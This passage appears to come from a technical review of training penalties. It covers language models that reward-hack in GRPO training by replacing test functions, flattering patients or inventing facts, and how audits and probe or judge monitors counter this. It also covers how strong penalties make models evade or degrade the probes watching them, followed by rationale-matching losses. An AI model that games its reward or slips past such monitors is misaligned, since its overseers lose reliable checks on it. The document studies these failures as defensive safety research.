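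| −100 | −3.75 | +0.34 | +0.23 |
| Limit | −3.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Cancelling one cheat's reward strengthens the push towards the other three, because passing becomes rarer in the group. Heavier penalties weaken that push but never reverse it. Going from −11.5 to −100 hardly changes the caught cheat's advantage, and mostly brings the advantages of uncaught cheats and honest failures closer together. A heavy penalty can still help here, since the four cheats' advantages add up to +3.0 at −2.5 and −0.7 at −11.5, but the total cannot go below −3.0, however large the penalty.

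Li and colleagues also observed the cap in a second environment, Countdown-Code, where a 3-billion-parameter model solves arithmetic puzzles and can cheat by altering the target number. They audited a random 28% of passing responses and enlarged the penalty on each caught cheat to make up for the cheats they missed. A caught cheat then received −5.94, on a scale where passing earns 1.2. This reduced cheating late in training to 0.8% without division by the standard deviation, but cheating levelled off at 19% with it. Each figure comes from one run.

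### Audit budgets and penalty sizes

The break-even arithmetic also applies to audits of randomly chosen responses. If audits cover a third of passing responses, and a cheat earns −2.5 when caught and 3.5 otherwise, the average cheat earns 1.5. That is well above the 0.5 for a failure, so cheating should persist. To break even, the reward for a caught cheat would have to be −5.5, or −26.5 if audits covered only a tenth of passing responses. The cap on advantages makes penalties that large less effective than their size suggests.

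Choosing carefully which responses to audit can reduce cheating when a larger penalty cannot. In a group of 16 responses where only cheats pass, an uncaught cheat has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one that passes, but 0.56 if 12 pass. Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they have audited a set share of all passing responses. They trained Qwen3-4B for 40 steps from a checkpoint at which 24% of responses were cheats. The table gives cheating as a share of all responses over the last ten steps.

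| Passing responses audited | Selection | Reward for a caught cheat | Late cheating | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 53% | 1 |
| 33% | Random groups | −2.5 | 36% to 52% | 3 |
| 33% | Random responses | −2.5 | 46% to 56% | 3 |
| 33% | Fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.0% to 0.2% | 3 |
| 20% | Fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.1% and 0.3% | 2 |
| 10% | Fewest passes first | −2.5 | 40% and 45% | 2 |
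| 10% | Fewest passes first | −11.5 | 8%, and rising | 1 |

With the penalty fixed at −2.5, the outcome depended on which groups the researchers audited and on whether the budget was 10% or 20%. Targeted audits also needed about half as many expensive checks as random ones, because their budget was tied to passing responses and shrank as cheating disappeared. The share of problems solved in late training did not differ detectably between targeted and random group audits. In Countdown-Code, however, the model trained with targeted audits scored 5.3 percentage points higher on test problems than one trained with random group audits. This too was a single pair of runs.

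At a budget of 10%, the heavier penalty of −11.5 suppressed cheating only temporarily. Cheating fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, and a developer who had stopped at step 20 would have concluded that the penalty worked. But cheating climbed to 10.2% by the last five steps. When the researchers continued the run with a fresh optimizer state, cheating reached 44.9% within ten steps.

Normalisation probably explains why quadrupling the deduction from the failure reward, from 3 to 12, had so little effect. The audits covered whole groups, and in a group made up of caught cheats and failures, a reward of −11.5 gives the same advantages as −2.5. The larger penalty changes the advantages only in audited groups that also contain genuine solutions. When Li and colleagues instead left the reward at −2.5 and multiplied the audits' effect on the normalised advantages by 3.1, late cheating at the same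 10% budget fell to 0.04%. This is again one run, but it suggests that a developer who needs a stronger correction should apply it after GRPO has normalised the rewards.

### Predicting the outcome before training

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, for a model whose reward comes from a checker that accepts some wrong answers, an audit-based correction lowers the probability of cheating only while it outweighs the ordinary reward's pressure towards cheating. That pressure can grow as cheats make up more of the accepted responses, so a correction that is strong enough at the start may later be too weak. If the audits cover every cheat the model produces and the pressure stays bounded, the long-run share of cheats among accepted responses has an upper bound proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight on the correction.

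Li and colleagues estimate at the start of a run whether the first updates would favour cheating on balance. They take about 1,000 prompts, apply the planned audits and penalty, and add up the advantages of all the cheats, weighting each group equally. A positive total means that the updates would favour cheating, and a negative total means that they would discourage it. Li and colleagues predicted that late cheating would stay at 10% or more if the total was positive and fall below 2% if it was negative.

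They recorded this prediction in advance for 16 runs, and it held in 13. They correctly predicted, for example, that targeted audits would fail at a 10% budget and succeed at 20%. The other three runs ended between the 2% and 10% thresholds. Two that were predicted to fall below 2% finished at 2.2% and 3.4%, and the run with the −11.5 penalty, which was predicted to stay at 10% or more, finished at 7.9%. The rule also matched 20 of 23 further runs for which they had not recorded a prediction.

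The rule is less reliable than this record suggests. It predicted cheating below 10% in the separately registered continuation of the −11.5 run, but the result was 40.5%. The size of the total was also a poor guide to the amount of cheating. One auditing method, which adjusted its choices during training, produced a more negative total than the standard method throughout but ended with more cheating, 47.8% against 31.3%. Li and colleagues did not compare their rule with a simpler one, and all the runs came from two environments and lasted 40 steps.

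It is also unclear what form the correction should take. Moya and colleagues leave the cheat's reward alone and add a separate update against cheating, adjusted so that it does not slow the rise in accepted responses. In their test, a small model had to replace digits in a sequence while the checker looked at only the last two. Ordinary training ended with 99.4% of answers accepted but only 2.2% correct. With audits of a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. Li and colleagues had to adapt the method for Countdown-Code because the original made their model collapse within one step. With the adapted version, cheating rose to 65%. They point out that the uncorrected reward still reinforces cheats at every step. The proof does not cover the adapted version, so the failure is better evidence that the method is hard to apply than evidence against the theorem.

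## What happens when the monitor penalty dominates the reward

A monitor penalty large enough to remove the incentive to cheat can also outweigh the reward for doing the task. Training then favours whatever behaviour lowers the monitor's score. Wong and colleagues measured both effects in Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it with GRPO under many versions of a monitor penalty, with ten seeds per experiment.

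### Three environments with a loophole

Most of the experiments use the coding environment described earlier, where the model can cheat by replacing the test function. In the second environment, the model answers medical questions from patients, who each suggest a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The model receives a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, so it can get some reward by flattering the patient.

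In the third environment, the model writes one-paragraph biographies, and the reward counts detail twice as heavily as accuracy or writing quality. Without a monitor, training raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 out of 1, while the share of claims that a reference text supported fell from 23% to 11%.

None of the three environments uses prompts that encourage cheating, unlike the HackTrace experiments. In the coding environment, all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems still ended in cheating.

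The researchers monitored the model with either a probe or a judge. The probe reads the model's internal activity and was trained on examples of deception unrelated to coding. The judge is Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model that reads the response and scores it. With a fixed penalty equal to the correctness reward, the model still cheated in most coding runs under either monitor. In many runs, it learned to cheat without the monitor flagging it.

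Simulated monitors made random errors, which gave the model no pattern to learn. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time matched or beat real monitors that had the same or higher accuracy before training.

### How form, weight and threshold change dominance

Wong and colleagues varied monitor reward dominance, the average size of the penalty relative to the other rewards in the first 20 training steps, in three ways:

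- **Form.** A proportional penalty grows with the monitor's score, so nearly every response loses something. A thresholded penalty takes a fixed amount from flagged responses only.
- **Weight.** The largest possible deduction was 0.5, 1 or 2 times the correctness reward, which is 1.5, 3 or 6 points.
- **Threshold.** A lower threshold flags more responses, both cheating and honest.

In an invented example, every program earns 0.5 for compiling and 20% earn another 3 for being correct, so the average reward before any penalty is 1.1. A 3-point penalty on 5% of responses averages 0.15, and dividing that by the average reward gives a dominance of about 0.14. Doubling the weight raises the dominance to 0.27. With the original weight, flagging 20% of responses raises it to 0.55, and a penalty proportional to the monitor's score gives 0.82 if the average score is 0.3.

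The threshold also determines how well the penalty separates cheating from honest work. The second and third columns below give the probe's measured flag rates on a set of coding responses with known labels. The last three give the share of honest attempts that must succeed for honesty to earn more on average than cheating, calculated from those rates using the break-even arithmetic in the previous section.

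| Probe threshold | Cheats flagged | Other responses flagged | Success needed at weight 0.5 | At weight 1 | At weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 79% | 59% | 17% |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 76% | 52% | 3% |

The model was solving about 35% of problems when cheating typically took hold. By this estimate, solving problems honestly yields more expected reward than cheating only at the highest weight and with one of the two lower thresholds. The estimate is rough because flag rates change during training, but it suggests why a light penalty or a high threshold achieved so little.

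### Less cheating, but a less reliable probe

Cheating tended to decrease as the monitor penalty became more dominant in the reward (r = −0.65).

The drawback of a dominant penalty showed up in the probe's scores. Wong and colleagues ran the same responses through the trained model and the original model and compared the scores. A negative difference, which they call negative representation drift, means that the probe detects less sign of cheating in the trained model's internal activity even though the text is identical. Dominance correlated with this difference at r = −0.24, so the scores tended to fall further under more dominant penalties.

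Dominance is much more weakly related to drift than to cheating. Squaring the correlations suggests that it accounts for about 42% of the variation in cheating but only 6% of the variation in drift. Part of the gap may be statistical, since the cheating rates pool ten seeds and the drift figures appear to come from individual runs. The drift result also applies only to probes, because dominance for the judges never exceeded 0.15 and so varied too little to analyse.

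Drift can weaken a probe even when the model behaves well. In one run, the researchers had set a low threshold, and the probe at first flagged about 60% of responses, all of them false alarms. Cheating never emerged during the 400 steps, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. But when the researchers tested it on known cheats, it caught only 48%, down from 89%. A developer who watched only the model's behaviour and the alarm rate would have thought the penalty was a complete success.

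This run shows a weakness of dominance as a measure. Dominance covers the steps before cheating emerges, so most of the penalties it counts are false alarms. A perfect monitor would have a dominance near zero in those steps, however heavily it later punished cheats. The correlation between higher dominance and less cheating therefore holds for the imperfect monitors in this study, where catching more cheats also meant flagging more honest work. The correlation does not imply that developers should seek high dominance for its own sake.

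### Runs that collapsed into wrong answers

When the proportional probe penalty was twice the correctness reward, 40% of runs degenerated. In those runs, almost all of the model's answers were wrong, and its success rate fell below half that of the untrained model.

The reward explains how this can happen. Suppose a genuine attempt succeeds with probability p, and its average monitor score is higher by d than that of an answer that makes no attempt. If both compile, the genuine attempt earns more only when

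p > w · d

where w is the weight as a multiple of the correctness reward. On a problem the model solves 20% of the time, a genuine attempt stops paying once d exceeds 0.4 at a weight of 0.5, 0.2 at a weight of 1, or 0.1 at a weight of 2. At the highest weight, then, a slight tendency for the monitor to suspect honest work is enough to make trying unprofitable. In one collapsed run that Wong and colleagues examined, nearly all the flagged responses were indeed false alarms.

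Their explanation is similar. With the penalty weighted at twice the correctness reward, the average proportional penalty was close to the correctness reward, so little incentive to solve the problem remained. A collapsed run may also have trouble recovering, because GRPO relies on differences in reward between responses, which are tiny once all responses earn nearly the same.

Degeneration was rare, occurring in 12 of 670 runs. Two of those 12 runs used a reward that gave partial credit for each test passed, so a monitor is not the only possible cause.

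### Dropping flagged responses

Training can leave out a flagged response instead of penalizing it, which Wong and colleagues call screening. The flagged response does not count towards the group's average, and it affects training only through the usual KL penalty.

Screening with a probe produced no drift, probably because screening drops flagged responses, so they aren't compared with anything. A penalty would score them below otherwise equal unflagged responses, so training would directly reward a lower monitor reading. But runs screened by a probe still sometimes cheated, and screening with a judge brought no benefit.

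Screening out the cheats a monitor catches removes most of the reinforcement for cheating but never penalizes it. For example, a GRPO group of 16 responses might contain 4 cheats and 12 honest failures. If the monitor catches all four cheats, the remaining responses have equal rewards and the group provides no learning signal. If it misses one, that cheat becomes the only pass among 13 responses, and its advantage rises from 1.68 without screening to 3.33.

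Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten seeds. The labels marked a response as a cheat only if it replaced the test function, passed its own tests and failed the real ones. Correct solutions that also replaced the test function stayed in training with full reward, so replacing the function became more common. Li and colleagues found the same problem when they cancelled a cheat's reward instead of reversing it.

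Screening also wastes data. A monitor with many false alarms removes honest responses too, and groups with few survivors contribute little to the update.

### Better designs in medical chat and biography

The researchers then tested their conclusions in the other two environments. They lowered the monitor's threshold and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. With a probe, they used screening, and with a judge, they switched to a more capable model.

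Easier training problems reduce cheating because honest work earns reward more often. In the coding environment, easier problems raised the untrained model's success rate from 20% to 49%, and the share of unmonitored runs in which the model cheated fell from 100% to 60%. Doubling the length of the easier runs barely changed the result, so the easier problems did not just delay cheating.

The table gives the change in the cheating rate compared with training without a monitor.

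| Environment | Monitor | Standard design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biography | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The judge design did this without lowering performance, while the probe design lowered it by 1.2 points. The probe also needed a threshold that raised the share of flattering answers caught from 18% to 75% but raised false alarms from 10% to 48%, so the developer would have to accept dropping almost half the honest answers.

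The biography probe remained weak, catching 68% of the invented facts in its own training data but only about 30% of the cheating responses that emerged during reinforcement learning. Easier data and screening made its results slightly worse, so the recommendations do not hold in every case. The researchers also used labelled examples from the same environments to choose the thresholds for these two probes. A developer facing an unknown loophole would not have such examples.

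These results all come from one small model that answered without written reasoning, in environments whose loopholes the researchers understood in advance. A larger model might adapt to a monitor in more complex ways, and cheating in a commercial training run would probably be more varied and harder to label.

### Penalties in the reward and in the loss

A monitor's score can also enter training through the loss, so that gradients flow through the monitor into the model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared this with a penalty in the reward, which they call reward shaping. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on programming problems whose test system had three loopholes, which the prompt described and told the model not to use. Before this training, the model used a loophole in 5 of 1,995 responses, while a published version trained in the same environment did so in about half.

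The monitors learned from synthetic text before training began and stayed fixed afterwards. One was a linear probe. Another, a difference-of-means monitor, scored the model's internal activity by its position along the direction from the average for honest text to the average for cheating text. The main one, RET, was a small network that compressed the model's activity into 128 numbers as the model wrote. One version of RET used one of those numbers as the cheating score, and the other combined all 128.

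In reward shaping, each flagged token received −4, and a response with many strongly flagged tokens lost its +4 reward for passing the tests. A failed response gets 0 for the tests, so this reverses the reward as Li and colleagues did, but token by token. The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it could have capped the penalty.

The researchers set the weight λ of each loss penalty so that the penalty's gradient norm roughly equaled that of the reinforcement learning loss, as measured on 48 ordinary responses and 8 cheating ones. They then held λ fixed for 720 steps, twice the length of the original training.

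| Where the monitor acted | Monitor | λ | Seeds with little cheating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | RET, single number | – | 3 of 3 |
| Reward | Linear probe | – | 3 of 3 |
| Loss | RET, all numbers combined | 16 | 2 of 3 |
| Loss | RET, single number | 3.5 | 0 of 3 |
| Loss | Linear probe | 0.212 | 0 of 3 |
| Loss | Difference of means | 0.00813 | 0 of 3 |

Both versions of RET kept cheating low for about the first 300 steps when they acted through the loss, so a shorter experiment might have favoured them. By step 720, ten of the twelve runs with a loss penalty had failed. Reward shaping kept cheating near zero throughout and produced more honest passes on new problems than training without a monitor.

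The researchers also fed 278 known cheating responses through each trained model to test its monitor. The monitors still flagged nearly all of them after reward shaping, but flagged none in any of the twelve runs trained with a loss penalty, including the two where the model hardly cheated. The single-number version of RET still ranked cheating tokens above honest ones almost perfectly, so resetting its alarm threshold might have restored it. The researchers did not test whether resetting the threshold during training would prevent the late failures.

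The comparison does not isolate the effect of placing the penalty in the loss, because a successful cheat kept its full reward in those runs, whereas reward shaping took that reward away. Matching the gradients on one batch also does not keep the penalty's effective strength constant during training, as CARE-WM showed for another penalty. Each monitor was tested at only one weight, so the failures do not rule out success at a different weight.

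Reward shaping can fail too. In the run with the difference-of-means monitor, which also flagged ordinary text, reward fell to zero and training stopped at step 90.

### Whether the weight or the signal matters more

These results give little support for the idea that an intermediate weight is generally best. Wong and colleagues counted both degenerated and cheating runs as failures, and the share of failed runs was still lower at higher weights when they pooled the probe and judge experiments. The proportional penalty clearly becomes risky at twice the correctness reward, but this result covers only one kind of penalty and doesn't identify a best weight.

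Changing the monitor could make a large difference even when the penalty scheme stayed the same. Before training, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 judged 85.7% and 85.2% of test responses correctly. Yet models trained under Qwen3 235B solved 12.7% of problems honestly, compared with 19.4% for models trained under GLM 5.1. GLM 5.1 lost less of its accuracy as the model being trained adapted.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test the form of the penalty more cleanly in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles where a forbidden file contained the answer. Without a monitor, the model opened the file in every attempt after about ten updates. They then subtracted a probe's score from the reward, and in one variant they also let gradients flow through the score, as a loss penalty does. At a weight of 0.4, both versions nearly eliminated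 cheating in three seeds, and honest success reached at least 96%.

When gradients flowed through the probe's score, its accuracy on known examples fell from 98% to 57% (chance is 50%). In the other variants, it stayed between 87% and 90%. Dropping flagged responses worked in only one of three seeds, which agrees with Wong's results.

The penalty in this experiment also had a built-in safeguard against dominating the reward. It depended on how a response's score compared with the others in its group, and it shrank as the group's task rewards became more alike. If all the task rewards were equal, the penalty was zero, so the monitor could never be the only source of feedback. This might prevent the kind of collapse that Wong and colleagues saw, although nobody has compared the two designs directly.

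Fel and colleagues also varied the weight in a second task, training two models to stop giving harmful answers. They required each model to keep 95% of its general ability and answer at least 80% of safe questions. Harmfulness started at about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a penalty in the loss, Mistral-7B stayed between 0.16 and 0.30 at weights up to 0.5. At weights of 1 and above, it became much less harmful but refused too many safe questions or lost too much general ability. With a monitor score in the reward, harmfulness fell below 0.1 at every strength from 0.25 to 4, and the model still met both requirements.

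This is the best evidence that the penalty's form, as a reward or a loss, can matter more than its weight, since no loss weight across a 16-fold range matched the reward version's result. The evidence is limited because each setting had one seed and the two methods used different monitors. The reward version also refused 14% to 20% of safe questions across the two models, compared with 2% to 10% for the loss version.

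A penalty in the loss can be effective. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) combined a probe loss with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. Training against fixed probes left harmful behaviour largely in place, but updating the probes after every training step reduced harm and improved honesty. A newly trained probe could still detect both properties afterwards. Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept their monitors fixed, which may have contributed to the late failures.

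When the monitor penalty dominates, the outcome also depends on how long training continues. In the harmfulness experiment, the monitor supplied the entire reward, and only a KL penalty towards a teacher model constrained the rest of the behaviour. This worked for 50 updates. Fel and colleagues then continued to 400 updates with Mistral and 1,000 with Llama. The original probe remained accurate and harmfulness stayed near 0.01, but the models filled their answers with moralizing or repeated refusals, and Mistral answered only 40% of safe questions and Llama 58%.

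## Weight sweeps for rationale matching

Rationale matching compares human marks on an input with an estimate of which parts the model used. One common estimate is the input gradient, which measures how quickly the model's output changes as each part of the input changes. Training can then penalize large gradients on parts marked as irrelevant. Another is an importance map, which scores every word or image region, for instance by how much attention it receives or how much deleting it changes the prediction.

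### A penalty on misleading evidence

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the gradient version for neural networks. Their loss has three parts:

L = cross-entropy + λ · Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

The cross-entropy term penalizes wrong answers, and the last term is an ordinary penalty on large parameters θ. In the middle term, pₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class k for example n. A_nd is 1 if someone has marked feature d of that example as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to marked features. Ross and colleagues did not try to enlarge the gradients on relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large those should be.

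Ross and colleagues found that the penalty worked best when it used the gradients of log probabilities rather than plain probabilities. Suppose a two-class model has log odds of 2x₁ + 3x₂, and x₂ is the feature to ignore. The gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to x₂ is 3(1 − 2p), where p is the probability of the first class. At p = 0.9 this is −2.4, which is squared to add 5.76 to the penalty before weighting, and at p = 0.999 it is about −3. The gradient of the plain probability is 3p(1 − p), which is 0.27 at p = 0.9 and only 0.003 at p = 0.999. A penalty on plain probabilities would therefore have little effect on a model that is confident for a bad reason.

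They tested the method by planting misleading cues. Decoy MNIST adds a small gray square to one corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training images, the shade of the square depends on the digit (a 7 always has shade 80 out of 255), while in the test images the shade is random. Without the penalty, a network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty applied and the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

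The second test added four measurements of iris flowers to medical data on breast tumours, so that the flower measurements also predicted the diagnosis. Without the penalty, average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. With the penalty, removing them barely changed accuracy.

These tests are good evidence of what the models relied on because they measure how changing the cue affects the answers, without using the gradients that training penalized. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, concluded from them that the penalty changes why a model makes its predictions. That seems right for a cue that someone has identified and marked.

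### The curve of accuracy against λ

Ross and colleagues found that accuracy was highest at intermediate values of λ, where the cross-entropy and the weighted penalty started out at similar sizes. Changing λ from there by a factor of ten in either direction made little difference. If λ was too small, the model kept using the cue, and if it was too large, the cross-entropy became negligible and the model did no better than guessing.

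They therefore advise raising λ until the two terms are about equal. In most of their experiments this meant λ = 1,000, so the unweighted penalty was roughly a thousandth of the cross-entropy. This is one of several rules for balancing losses by size, and it is useful here because it needs no test data. But the two terms can be equal in size even when the marks are wrong, or when the model has found another bad cue that nobody marked.

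A further experiment explored the range between the extremes, using small colour images that a model could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without a penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. As λ and the number of images with marked corners increased, the strongest gradients moved gradually to the top row, without the sudden jump that theory allows, and over a wide range the model used a mixture of both rules. The switch needed about 1,000 marked images, or 50 if every training batch included some of them.

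### Why validation accuracy picks the wrong weight

Developers usually train with several weights and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. Ross and colleagues warn against this when the training and validation data contain the same misleading cue.

Choosing λ by validation accuracy can fail badly on Decoy MNIST. A validation set split off from the training images would contain the same informative squares, so the unpenalized network would probably score about 99% on it, while a network that ignored the squares would score about 96%. The developer would choose λ = 0 to gain three points, and lose about 41 points once the squares stopped being informative.

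More validation data of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice, because the cue predicts the answer in those data and any penalty on using it appears to hurt performance. Only data in which the cue is absent or scrambled can show the penalty's benefit, and to collect such data the developer must at least suspect what the cue is.

### Too much weight on the rationales

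In text, the marks usually show which words are relevant, and the loss discourages the model from relying on the others. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, trained classifiers this way with a method called CREX. CREX scores a word by deleting short phrases that contain it and measuring how much the prediction changes. One part of the loss penalizes importance outside the marked words. Another part deletes the marked words and rewards the model for changing its prediction and giving the remaining words roughly equal importance.

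They measured the divergence between the importance scores and the human marks on new reviews, which they call credibility (lower is better). They also trained classifiers on 1,500 film reviews and tested them on two other collections of film reviews that they had not used for training or tuning. The results for a convolutional network were as follows.

| | Divergence from marks | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on Kaggle reviews | Accuracy on Polarity sentences |
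|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale loss | 2.86 | 93.7% | 74.3% | 60.7% |
| CREX, λ = 0.05 | 2.24 | 93.8% | 78.4% | 63.2% |

The method gave almost no benefit on the original test set, so a developer who tested only there would have had no reason to use it. Other networks gained less on outside reviews, with the gain falling to half a point on the Kaggle reviews for one that used attention.

When Du and colleagues raised λ above 0.05, both credibility and outside accuracy got worse, and they fell sharply beyond λ = 0.25. Together with the result at λ = 0, this means a small, nonzero weight worked best. Each figure is an average of three runs.

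Surprisingly, agreement with the marks falls when the weight on agreement rises. This does not contradict the monotonicity result, which covers only the loss minimised in training, because credibility is a different measure taken on different reviews. Du and colleagues think the network overfitted to the rationales. The form of the loss may have contributed, because any change in the prediction when the marked words are removed lowers the loss. A network could therefore also lower it by becoming more confident in the right answer without those words, and at a high weight the classification loss may be too weak to prevent this.

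The best λ also varied widely between networks. On the film reviews it was 0.05 for the convolutional network, 0.001 for a recurrent one and 0.0002 for the one with attention. Ross and colleagues used a weight 20,000 times the largest of these. Most of that gap must come from the two losses having different units, so the threshold of 0.25 can't be applied to a different loss or network.

### Better rationales without better answers

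If a model makes errors because it uses the wrong words, a model that finds the right words should make fewer. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) examined this with a two-part model in which an extractor selects words and a predictor receives only those words. The rationale loss trains the extractor to select the words that people marked.

The table shows answer accuracy, with the match between selected and marked words in brackets. The match is an F1 score out of 100, which is high only if the extractor selects most of the marked words and few others. The tasks are reading comprehension (MultiRC), checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI).

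| Dataset | Ordinary model | Extractor without human marks | Extractor with human marks | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.2% (22.2) | 67.0% (46.5) | 71.2% (57.1) |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 88.3% (22.6) | 90.7% (68.4) | 91.5% (81.2) |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 88.9% (40.6) | 87.8% (58.7) | 90.1% (59.6) |

On MultiRC, human marks doubled the rationale match and slightly lowered accuracy. On E-SNLI, the match rose by 18 points and accuracy fell by one point. A closer match is evidently not enough to improve accuracy. But the two goals do not always conflict, since the best variant has the closest match and the highest accuracy in every row.

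Carton and colleagues attribute the weak results to the kind of error the extractor makes. When they gave a trained model only the human-marked words from MultiRC, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. Removing marked words at random erased this gain once about 40% of them were missing. Adding as many irrelevant words as there were marked ones did much less harm. The plain loss penalizes missed and superfluous words equally, although missed words reduce accuracy far more. The best MultiRC variant weighted the loss on marked words five times as heavily as the loss on other words.

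They also tried overall weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 on the rationale loss, as part of a search over 72 combinations of settings for MultiRC and FEVER. Some of the best combination's lead may come from selecting it out of so many. The improvement on E-SNLI is small enough to be chance. In their analysis, the higher weight on marked words gave the most consistent benefit. This suggests that a developer may gain more from changing what the loss counts as an error than from changing λ.

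The best variants label each word as selected or not and let the predictor read everything, rather than hiding the unselected words. The predictor can therefore use words the extractor omitted, but the selected words may not be the ones it used. Some of these variants' accuracy came from giving the predictor access to unselected words, which makes the rationale less informative about the prediction.

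### What the trained models rely on

By 2024, several studies had reported that training models to match human highlights improved their accuracy on new kinds of text, and attributed the gain to the models using better evidence. Ferreira and colleagues tested that explanation. Their top-layer attention result, described earlier, already counted against it, because the whole-network measure DecompX hardly changed.

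They also tried training against attention rollout, an estimate that combines the attention of all layers, so a network cannot satisfy it by adjusting the top layer alone. With an ordinary weighted loss, the rollout scores rose only from 27.9 to 28.7 out of 100. The researchers had chosen their settings by classification performance, which favoured models on which the explanation loss had little effect. Larger values of λ did lower that loss, but the classification loss rose faster than it had with top-layer attention.

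They replaced the weight on the explanation loss with a limit, so that training minimised the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss close to the lowest achievable. The table shows average results over 15 seeds for a classifier trained on short film-review sentences. The last four columns are F1 scores on other sets of reviews.

| Training | Agreement by DecompX | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
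|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 58.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Top-layer attention, weighted | 58.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout, weighted | 58.6 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Rollout, with a limit | 76.9 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

The two weighted versions did better on other reviews, though DecompX showed no sign that they relied more on the highlighted words. The limited version clearly relied on them more and did worse on every set. Across individual runs, agreement with the highlights did not predict performance on other reviews. The weighted versions did better largely because they had fewer bad runs. On the Movies set, for example, the spread between seeds fell from 4.4 points to 2.4 with top-layer attention.

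This is strong evidence against the usual explanation for the gains, though it comes from one model and one task. It does not contradict the results on Decoy MNIST, where the marks identified a few pixels that carried no information at test time, so a model lost nothing by ignoring them. In a film review, the unmarked words are often informative, and a model that must ignore them loses useful evidence. It is therefore much safer to use a rationale loss to rule out a known bad cue than to restrict a model to the words an annotator highlighted.

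### Random rationales as a control

If better evidence does not explain the gains, the auxiliary loss may be helping as general regularization, making the model fit its training data less closely whatever the marks contain. Training with random marks tests this directly. If random marks help as much as true ones, the content of the true marks did not contribute to the gains.

Shrestha and colleagues ran this control on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. Their 2020 paper, *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!*, examined HINT and SCR, two methods that make a model more sensitive to image regions that people consider relevant. In the benchmark, VQA-CPv2, the common answers differ between training and testing, so a model that guesses from the question's wording does badly. A standard model scored 40.1% on it, and the published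 result with HINT was 46.7%.

When the researchers replaced the human importance scores with random numbers between 0 and 1, accuracy was about the same. It still improved when they drew new random numbers in every pass through the data, so the gain didn't depend on the model using the same regions consistently. For these methods on this benchmark, the gain was therefore not evidence that the model had better reasons for its answers. A likely explanation is that any such disturbance makes the model less likely to guess the answer from the question alone.

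*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), a later reply, disputes how far this generalises. It argues that the usual tests include many questions for which the model's input lacks the relevant visual information, so no method could ground its answer properly. The training marks have a similar fault. On another dataset, GQA, matching objects by position labelled an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were. If more than half of the "true" marks are wrong, a tie between them and random marks is weaker evidence about what accurate marks could do.

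CREX provides two more controls. A variant that used no human marks and only favored having few important words raised accuracy by 1.4 points on the Kaggle reviews and 0.7 on the Polarity sentences. The full method gained 4.1 and 2.5 points, so roughly a third of the improvement needed no human knowledge. The rest seems to have depended on the content of the marks, because making 10% of them wrong significantly lowered accuracy on both datasets, while leaving some out did little harm.

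The work on input gradients points the same way. Ross's thesis also finds that penalizing the gradients on all inputs equally, with no marks, is alone enough to make networks harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. But in the experiment with two rules, the choice of which pixels to penalize mattered greatly. When the researchers penalized everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalizing the corners instead made accuracy worse on small datasets.

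Such controls need their own weight sweeps. The same λ may have a different effective strength for random marks than for true ones, so it is fairer to compare each kind at its own best weight. Changing the evidence itself, as with the randomised squares in Decoy MNIST, is still the better test of what a model relies on, because models trained with either kind of mark could reach the same accuracy for different reasons.

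### Supervising the reasoning of language models

For language models, the marked evidence can be a written chain of reasoning. Some recent systems reason in hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally, instead of in words. CODI and SIM-CoT each use an auxiliary loss to tie these states to written reasoning. CODI trains the states to match the hidden states the model has when it reads the written version, while SIM-CoT trains a separate decoder to reconstruct the written steps from the states.

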